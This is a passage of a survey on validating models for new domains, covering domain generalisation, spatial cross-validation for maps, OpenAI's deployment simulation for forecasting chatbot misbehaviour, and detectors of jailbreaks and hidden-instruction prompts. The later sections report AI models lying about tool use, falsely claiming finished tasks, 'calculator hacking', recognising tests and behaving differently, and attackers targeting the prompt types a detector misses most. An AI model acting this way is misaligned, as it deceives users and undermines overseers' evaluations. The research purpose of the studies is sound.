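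### The reply from Li, Gouk and Hospedales

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reach the opposite conclusion about choosing models. They argue that DomainBed's 20 combinations of settings and three repeats were far too few to tune deep networks reliably, so its comparison of the rules for choosing models was mostly noise.

Their case starts from a mathematical bound. Suppose there are n training domains with m examples each, drawn from one population of domains, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model in the class satisfies

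expected error on new domains ≤ average training error + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

R stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of the chosen kind can fit pure noise. Adding patients shrinks the terms in mn, but only adding hospitals shrinks the terms in n. Because a flexible model can overfit to particular hospitals as well as to particular patients, Li and colleagues expect the best model for a new domain to be simpler than the best one for familiar domains. Testing on data from familiar hospitals can't reveal overfitting to those hospitals.

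To test this without the randomness of deep networks, they trained linear classifiers on fixed features, usually taken from a pretrained network (one already trained broadly on other data). These classifiers have only one important setting, the strength of regularisation (the penalty for complexity), so the researchers could thoroughly test a wide range of values.

The 11 comparisons used six datasets and, in most cases, two sets of features. Leave-one-domain-out validation gave higher accuracy than validation on familiar data in eight of them, and accuracy lower by at most 0.2 points in the other three. The average gain was 1.9 points, and the largest was on Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%. Leave-one-domain-out validation also led to stronger regularisation in all 11 comparisons, as the theory predicts.

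Li and colleagues call this result decisive. It is strong evidence for models with one setting that a developer can search thoroughly. But someone tuning a deep network has many settings to choose and can do only a few runs, and the DomainBed experiment is closer to that situation. Li and colleagues also left out Colored MNIST.

The two experiments are compatible. Accuracy on familiar data measures slightly the wrong thing, but it is much less noisy than accuracy on left-out domains, which measures the right thing. The noise matters less when there are many domains and the models take little compute to train. This may be why leave-one-study-out validation usually chose better models in the infection study, which used small networks and data from 18 studies.

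### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many datasets the points fell close to a single rising line. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new example by finding the most similar ones in the training data. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but rarely off it.

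The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the pattern is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

The table shows how closely the models followed it. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

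| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | A new test set collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
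| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Suppose a developer has already tested two old wildlife models, A and B, at a new camera site. A's accuracy was 84.1% on familiar cameras and 65.5% at the new site, and B's was 97.7% and 88.5%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.4. A third model, C, scores 93.3% on familiar cameras, which is 1.5 on the probit scale. The forecast for C at the new site is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.8, or 78.8%.

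The developer could make this forecast only because someone had already collected and labelled photographs at the new site. Without them, the developer doesn't know the slope or the offset. At another site the slope might be the same and the offset −1.0:

| Model | Familiar cameras | First site (offset −0.4) | Second site (offset −1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 65.5% | 42.1% |
| C | 93.3% | 78.8% | 57.9% |
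| B | 97.7% | 88.5% | 72.6% |

The models rank in the same order at both sites, but C's accuracy differs by 21 points. In-distribution accuracy can predict how models rank even when it is a poor guide to their actual accuracy at a new site. To estimate the offset for a site with no labelled data, a developer needs results from other sites outside the training data, which means leaving some domains out. Miller and colleagues think a developer who has seen a linear relationship under one shift can reasonably expect one under similar shifts, although the offset could still differ.

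They also give a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. Each example consists of d measurements, and the two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the new domain the centres move to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

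The right-hand side is small when d is large, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The shift therefore affects all the classifiers in nearly the same way, and they lie close to a line with slope α/γ. This argument fails if the shift depends on the classifiers, for example if an attacker studies them before choosing Δ. Pretraining can also move a model off the line in a useful direction if the broader data contain information about Δ.

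### Unseen hospitals and a looser line

Accuracy on familiar data was a much weaker predictor on Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, where models must recognise tumours at a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large even after they averaged each model over ten training runs.

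They tested three WILDS datasets. Accuracy on familiar data tracked accuracy on new data most closely for the satellite dataset, whose test images come from later years but from regions already in the training data. The relationship was weakest for the wildlife cameras and the hospitals, the two datasets with entirely new sites, which are what leave-one-domain-out validation is meant to test. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

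DomainBed's datasets fall in between. For *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab gave about 12,000 networks ordinary training on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. They ranked the networks by error on familiar domains and by error on unseen ones. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical, averaged 0.71, and R² averaged 0.61. One of their examples shows why the level of accuracy on an unseen domain is hard to predict. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees did much better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. Each network has only one accuracy on familiar domains, so that number can't distinguish between the two unseen ones.

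The very high R² values for CIFAR-10 also come from unusually varied collections of models, some of which were trained on only 1% of the training data. It is easy to rank a terrible model below an excellent one, but harder for a developer to choose between 20 fairly good candidates. A line that fits closely over the whole range of accuracy may not help much within the narrow range those candidates cover.

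### When better familiar accuracy means worse results elsewhere

On some datasets, higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined the tissue slides. They took ten networks trained by the dataset's creators, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer from ten random starting points for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They produced another 24,000 with a method that pushes classifiers trained side by side to rely on different features.

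In nearly all of the ten networks, more passes through the data raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The effect was small among the 1,000 ordinary classifiers and obvious among the 24,000 diverse ones. In some networks, both accuracies rose at first, then in-distribution accuracy kept rising while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The same decline appeared at a second hospital outside the training data. A developer who had held out either hospital would therefore probably have stopped training at a better point for the other than one who relied on in-distribution accuracy.

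Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such cases because of how they picked models. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern changed to a vertical band. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy also hides the falling pattern, because it excludes any model that is less accurate on familiar data but more accurate elsewhere. The better of DomainBed's two legitimate rules chooses models by their accuracy on familiar domains, so it would pass over such a model even if one were among the 20 candidates.

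They then trained standard models on five other datasets, with ten random starts for each method, and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four:

- Sorting abstracts of scientific papers by subject, with test papers from a different period, gave a clear trade-off.
- So did waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the usual link between birds and backgrounds is reversed in the test images.
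- On online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, the trade-off was pronounced when the researchers retrained the whole network and minimal when they retrained only the last layer.
- Yearbook portraits from different periods showed a mostly positive relationship, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

On the fifth, which used hospital records to predict readmission, the two accuracies mostly rose together. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are, where one accuracy falls as the other rises. Their results show that a developer can't assume the two will rise together, but not that inverse patterns are normal.

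Their explanation is that some features help on familiar data but mislead elsewhere. They prove for linear regression that adding such a feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it in a new domain if the feature's link with the answer changes enough there.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify wrong labels as another cause. In one experiment, they trained a small network on a version of Colored MNIST until it fit every training label, including those they had deliberately made wrong. They then tested it on correctly labelled digits whose colours were a weaker clue to the label than in training. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were, one rose as the other fell.

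They repeated this on satellite images with more than 400 models, after adding a misleading link between region and label and corrupting each training label with 50% probability. Models that memorised the corrupted labels showed the inverse pattern. Models that stopped short of memorising them showed a rising pattern, and models trained on clean labels showed a stronger rising pattern despite the misleading link.

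The relevant features of an image don't match a wrong label, so a network has to use irrelevant details to memorise it, and those are the details that change in a new domain. More data doesn't always help. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, Sanyal and colleagues found that when some labels were wrong, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

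Hospital labels contain mistakes too, but rarely are close to half of the labels wrong, and many developers stop training before a network has memorised its data. The experiment matters mainly because its satellite images come from the same collection in which Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984. Whether accuracy follows the line depends on the labels and the training as well as the task.

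### Benchmarks that don't test for misleading cues

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks with accuracy on the line are misspecified for testing whether models rely on misleading cues. Suppose that some models rely on such a cue more than others. The cue helps on familiar data, so these models have higher in-distribution accuracy. If the cue reversed in the test domain, they would do worse there, and the correlation between the two accuracies would weaken or turn negative. Accuracy on the line therefore suggests that the test domain contains no harmful reversal, so a model can do well on that benchmark and still depend on the cue.

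Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's description of their datasets supports this. They write that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, moving to another domain changes how the images look but probably not which labels are right. The recalculated average earlier in this section, which made the two selection rules look nearly equal, leaves out Colored MNIST, the only one of the seven datasets built to contain a reversed cue.

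A benchmark without reversals may still be the right one for forecasting. If new hospitals differ from old ones mostly in their scanners and staining, a dataset with only those differences is realistic, and in-distribution accuracy may rank models well on it. The argument against such a benchmark is stronger when a reversal is plausible and would do serious harm. For instance, a model might learn that X-rays from a portable machine usually show very sick patients, and then be deployed at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

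Leaving domains out can expose such a cue only if it already behaves differently in one of the familiar domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports results for Colored MNIST with a fourth domain added. When colour in the new domain had its usual relationship to the label (+70%), accuracy on the worst domain remained far below accuracy on the typical one. The gap was much smaller when the new domain was a second reversed one (−80%), because the training data then always included at least one reversed domain.

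With the original three domains, leave-one-domain-out validation clearly exposes a problem that pooled validation on familiar data would miss. A model trained on the two domains where colour is helpful does well on new examples from both, but if it relies on colour alone, it scores about 10% on the third. Although leave-one-domain-out validation was the worst way to choose a model on this dataset, a developer who looked at the separate scores instead of their average would see this failure.

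## The view that tests should copy the deployment

As Leinonen and colleagues noted, the right kind of cross-validation depends on whether the model will be used at the hospitals that supplied its data or at new ones. Some researchers conclude that leaving a domain out has no value in itself. In their view, a test predicts performance well when its inputs resemble those the model will receive after deployment, so developers should design the test to copy the deployment.

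Many deployments fall between those two cases. Someone making a map, for example, needs predictions for some places right beside the training data and others far away.

### Leaving out parts of the Amazon

Ecologists have argued for years about how to validate the models they use to make maps. They might measure forest biomass (the weight of living plant matter) at a few hundred places, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. If the measurements are clustered, a random split puts most test points close to a training point, where prediction is easier because nearby places tend to be alike. Many ecologists therefore leave out whole blocks of land, which is leave-one-domain-out validation with regions as the domains. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer,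 2026) cites a study of biomass in central Africa in which the R² of a model's predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the validation method.

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected to leaving regions out when validating a model. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 km by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin as the truth. This let them calculate a model's real error over the whole area, which mapmakers normally can't do. They drew 500 one-kilometre squares, trained a model on them using 28 climate, terrain, soil and satellite variables, and compared several estimates of its error with the real one. They repeated this 500 times each for evenly spread, random and clustered samples.

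Random splits estimated the error with almost no bias when the training squares were evenly spread or random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error under all three patterns. One left out blocks of land, and the other, which did worst, tested one square at a time after removing all training data within 350 km of it. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area, so a test square in the middle was much further from any training data than almost any square on the real map.

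Wadoux and colleagues would prefer that mapmakers avoid cross-validation and instead take new measurements at places chosen at random, with every place on the map having a known chance of selection. In the experiment, 500 such places gave an unbiased estimate that varied little between repeats. Their opponents agree that this method is best, but new measurements are expensive and some places are hard to reach, so most ecologists still rely on cross-validation.

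The experiment is weaker evidence against leaving out hospitals. Every model in it mapped the area its training data came from, whereas a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere contributed no training data. Wadoux and colleagues also didn't test leaving out each cluster of measurements in turn, which is the closest equivalent to leaving out a hospital. They thought this would correct the overly optimistic estimates that random splits give for clustered data, but would probably make them too pessimistic.

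### Folds that match the distances

A compromise is to make the test exactly as hard as the map. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. Their method tests one point at a time and removes some of its neighbours from the training data, until the distances between test points and training points resemble those between the map and the training points. It needs a new model for every point, which takes too long for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, therefore developed a version with k folds:

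1. For each place on the map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Check whether the training points lie closer to each other than the map's places lie to them. If they don't, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, sort the training points into q clusters by location, and combine the clusters into k folds so that neighbouring clusters go into different folds. Do this for many values of q, from k up to the number of training points.
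4. For each arrangement, measure the distance from every training point to the nearest one outside its own fold.
5. Keep the arrangement whose distances best match those from step 1.

To measure the match, let F(r) be the share of distances that are no longer than r. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_test(r) − F_map(r)| dr

If the two lists of distances are equally long, W is simply the average difference between them after sorting both from shortest to longest.

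In a hypothetical example, eight air-quality stations stand along a 50 km road, two in each of four towns. They are at kilometres 0, 1, 6, 7, 43, 44, 49 and 50, so there are two towns at each end and a long gap between them. The map will show predictions for kilometres 4, 10, 16, 22, 28, 34, 40 and 46. From shortest to longest, the distances from those places to the nearest station are 2, 2, 3, 3, 9, 9, 15 and 15 km. With two folds, the algorithm has three main options.

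| What the folds separate | Distances from test stations to training stations (km) | W |
|---|---|---|
| The two stations in each town | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.25 |
| Neighbouring towns | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.25 |
| The two ends of the road | 36, 36, 37, 37, 42, 42, 43, 43 | 32.25 |

For neighbouring towns, the differences are 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 9 and 9, which average 34 / 8 = 4.25, and the algorithm selects this arrangement. Leaving out a whole end of the road would make the test far too hard, and splitting each town's pair would make it too easy. Even the best match is rough, because a quarter of the map's places lie 15 km from a station and no test station lies more than 6 km from its training data. The estimate would probably still be somewhat optimistic.

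In simulations with 100 training points in Spain and Portugal, Linnenbrink and colleagues got reasonably reliable error estimates from matched folds under all five sampling patterns they tried. A closer match in distance usually gave a better estimate, and W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far off the estimates were. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W explained only 28%, and matched folds gave overly optimistic estimates when the training points were strongly clustered. Distance is a convenient but imperfect proxy for difficulty, because places that are close together can be very different.

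The choice of folds can substantially change the estimated accuracy on real data. Milà (2025), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, applied the method to Spanish weather and pollution stations. The 195 temperature stations are well spread out, so the algorithm selected random folds and R² stayed at about 0.9. The 124 stations for fine-particle pollution are concentrated in a few regions, and R² fell from 0.34 with random folds to 0.20 with matched ones. The true figure is unknown because the rest of the map has no measurements.

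Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) reran the Amazon experiment with a wider range of sampling patterns, including one where all the training points lay outside the region to be mapped. Matched folds gave reliable estimates except in that case, where every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. Even leaving out blocks of land was too optimistic there, though it had been too pessimistic for filling in a map. The exception matters for leave-one-domain-out validation because a new region is the experiment's closest equivalent to a new hospital. They recommend trusting the estimate only where conditions resemble those in the training data, which they call the model's area of applicability.

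### Giving the test cases different weights

Developers can also keep the test cases they have and change how much each one counts. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe each case by its surroundings and its distance from the training data, and call this description T. They want the average error over the cases that the model will meet in deployment. The ideal weight for a test case is

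w(T) = (how common T is in deployment) / (how common T is in the test)

Suppose 80% of pollution stations are in cities, but cities make up 10% of the map. Suppose also that a model's average squared error is 9 in cities and 3 in the countryside. An ordinary average over the stations gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Weighting the stations to match the map gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. Leaving out one whole city at a time would not correct this imbalance, since most of the test cases would still be urban.

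In Brenning and Suesse's simulations, leaving out blocks of land tended to overestimate the error. Distance matching removed the bias when the training points were clustered, but not when they over-represented one kind of environment. Weighting nearly removed it in both situations, as long as the test cases covered a wide range of distances.

Brenning and Suesse then mapped nitrogen dioxide in Germany using 503 stations, half of which stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Their weighted estimate of the map's error was 15 to 35% lower than the estimates from most other methods. They think the other estimates were too pessimistic, which is plausible because pollution varies more in cities, but they had no independent rural measurements to confirm it. So much of the weight fell on a few rural stations that the 503 were equivalent to only about 63 equally weighted ones. Weighting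 also can't correct the estimate for parts of the map that no station resembles.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Companies that run chatbots can copy a deployment more directly than mapmakers, because they have records of what people asked the previous model. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

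1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
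5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

This procedure doesn't require the conversations to come from a domain the new model has never seen. The hospital equivalent would be to run a new model on last month's patients at the hospital that plans to use it.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. The researchers removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex, so the forecasts apply to ordinary chat.

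They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to have finished a task. Most are rare, occurring in about 2 to 320 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That set covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. For the second, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

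### Direction and level

Knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps in deciding whether to release a model. Over three releases, the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

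Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed were in extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe reply to the prompts on this topic, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. Without extremism, simulation correctly predicted nine of the ten large changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Simulation's advantage therefore came partly from covering a topic on which the difficult prompts produced no unsafe replies. That is a real advantage, but ten cases are too few to show much beyond that.

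Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the simulation can separate common misbehaviour from rare, and the old model's rates already provide much of that information. The table compares the two forecasts for GPT-5.4 in six categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation forecast | Real rate |
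|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation gave excellent warning of the rise in lying about tools, which became three times as common. But it did better than the no-change forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where the change was smaller. A developer can't use this pattern to choose between the forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

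The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking also best shows what simulation can add, because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and the researchers found that their automatic search would have caught it before release. However, they ran that test after they already knew about the problem.

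The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. These didn't beat either simpler forecast by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The figures above come from this second set, with some later corrections to the simpler forecasts. After the corrections, the second set narrowly beat the forecast based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had seen the outcomes by then.

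### Which part of the copy was wrong

A simulation can fail because users start asking for different things or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which were not available before release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

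The first ratio shows the effect of using old conversations, and the second shows the effect of the simulated setting. If the forecast is 10, the replay on new conversations gives 15 and the real rate is 30, then the old conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the simulated setting makes it too low by a further factor of 2. The two effects can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

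For GPT-5.4, the simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the real setting perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Developers therefore have to copy more than the inputs, including what the tools do if the model uses them.

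Copying the deployment is hardest for coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. They tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, asking GPT-5.4 to pick which of two continuations was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't show how accurate forecasts for coding agents will be after release.

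### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Another reason to copy the deployment is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured this ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, in three ways with GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
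| The model reasons about how its overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The ordinary tests included exam questions, coding problems and tests for deception, and the model often recognised them by their format. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

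For these measurements, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. In a test before release, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecasts suggest that this wasn't a serious problem. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, it mentioned being in a test about 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release.

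### Old conversations that anyone can use

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in real use.

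95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise for most decisions about a single risk, but the real rates span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts still separate common problems from rare ones. They also give some indication of which models are worse. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, and the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real ones. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources of conversations directly for three models and found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

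WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they presumably calculated the two averages differently. Still, it makes sense that WildChat did worse on these six, because about two thirds of the replayed conversations contain at most two user messages, and few people in 2023 were asking chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools.

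Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

### When the future doesn't look like the past

In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI again estimated rates of harmful content from conversations resembling real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

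All the methods in this section require information about the future. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that nobody can match folds to a map whose borders are unknown, and that the estimate may no longer hold if the borders change. Deployment simulation requires conversations similar to those the new model will have. Four releases in eight months, all for the same chat product, are an easy case for this method. But if a new model can do things the old one couldn't, people will ask it for things that aren't in the records.

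Tests that copy the deployment can miss rare disasters even if users don't change. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one case. They suggest deliberately oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but they haven't yet shown that this works for their forecasts. They still recommend separate tests designed to provoke such failures.

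Neither OpenAI study compared its forecasts with a leave-one-domain-out score. To do so, a developer could leave one type of use, such as medical questions, out of a model's safety training, measure how often the model misbehaves there, and compare both that score and a simulation's forecast with the real rate after release. None of these studies of maps or chatbots did this. For language models, the claim that copying the deployment gives better forecasts than leaving a domain out therefore rests on general reasoning and the evidence from maps.

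## The view that past domains say little about attackers or test-aware models

Deployment simulation works when people use a new model much as they used the old one. An adaptive attacker instead studies a particular model or defence and chooses inputs to make it fail, so the inputs depend on the model. Some researchers therefore think that results on past domains, including held-out ones, are weak evidence of how a model will cope with attackers. Models that can recognise tests pose a similar problem.

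### Average error and worst-case error

For a finished model f, let error(f, P) be its average error on a domain P. Under Geras and Sutton's assumptions, a held-out-domain score estimates the average of error(f, P) over a population of domains.

An attacker can choose from some set A of domains, and does so after the developer has finished the model:

worst-case error = maximum over P in A of error(f, P)

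Geras and Sutton's proof requires the new domain to be interchangeable with the old ones. A new hospital may meet this condition, but an attack designed against f does not, because a different model would have led to a different attack. The set A can also include attacks unlike anything in the population the developer sampled.

The average error across domains puts only a loose limit on the worst case. If the average error is e, at most a share e/t of the domains can have an error of t or more. An average error of 5% thus allows a model to be wrong half the time on a tenth of all domains, or every time on a twentieth. A hospital that buys the model probably won't be one of these domains, but an attacker can search for them. Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

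### Detecting attacks from unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied leave-one-domain-out validation to detectors that screen the prompts people send to language models. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, jailbreaks meant to get around a model's safety training, instructions hidden in emails or other documents, and attempts to extract secret information. The harmless ones included ordinary questions and company emails.

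The main detector was a logistic regression that classified each prompt as malicious or harmless. Its inputs were the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers this language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin merged two datasets with the same set-up, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and leaving datasets out gave 0.912. Fomin calculated the second figure from the pooled predictions of all 17 rounds, because 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts and an AUC requires both. Fomin repeated the comparison with detectors built on three other language models, and the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across all four models.

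The accuracy on individual datasets varied much more than these averages suggest. The table shows seven of the 17.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct requests for harmful content | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
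| HarmBench | Requests for harmful content | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Harmless questions and instructions | 99.6% |
| Enron | Harmless company emails | 82.6% |

The average over all 17 datasets was 81.8% when weighted by size and 80.6% when each dataset counted equally. A detector that missed everything in three datasets and got about 98% right in the other 14 could also average 80.6%, and a developer who saw only the average couldn't tell the two apart.

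Attackers can also lower a detector's average catch rate by changing which requests they send. If they sent equal numbers of requests like those in AdvBench and HarmBench, the detector would catch about 67%. If they noticed that the HarmBench-like requests got through more often and sent only those, the same detector would catch about 43%.

### What the prompt study measured

Fomin's results are a good argument for leaving whole datasets out of training. Random splits made the detector look almost perfect, partly because a detector can do well on them by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. If a dataset contains only attacks, knowing the source is enough to give the right answer. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset. Using the same raw activations as the main detector, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest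 dataset. With a version of the activations designed to be easier to interpret, it was right 96.6% of the time.

It is less clear how much of the gap this explains. Fomin identified 14 features in the interpretable version whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and training the detector to ignore the source, also failed to close the gap. The gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of attacks and harmless prompts, so it was not confined to datasets with only one kind of prompt.

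A new dataset can still be quite similar to the old ones, so results can depend on what counts as a domain. When Fomin held out HarmBench, the training data still included AdvBench, which also contains harmful requests. Holding out both lowered accuracy on harmful requests by a further 26.5 points, to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point.

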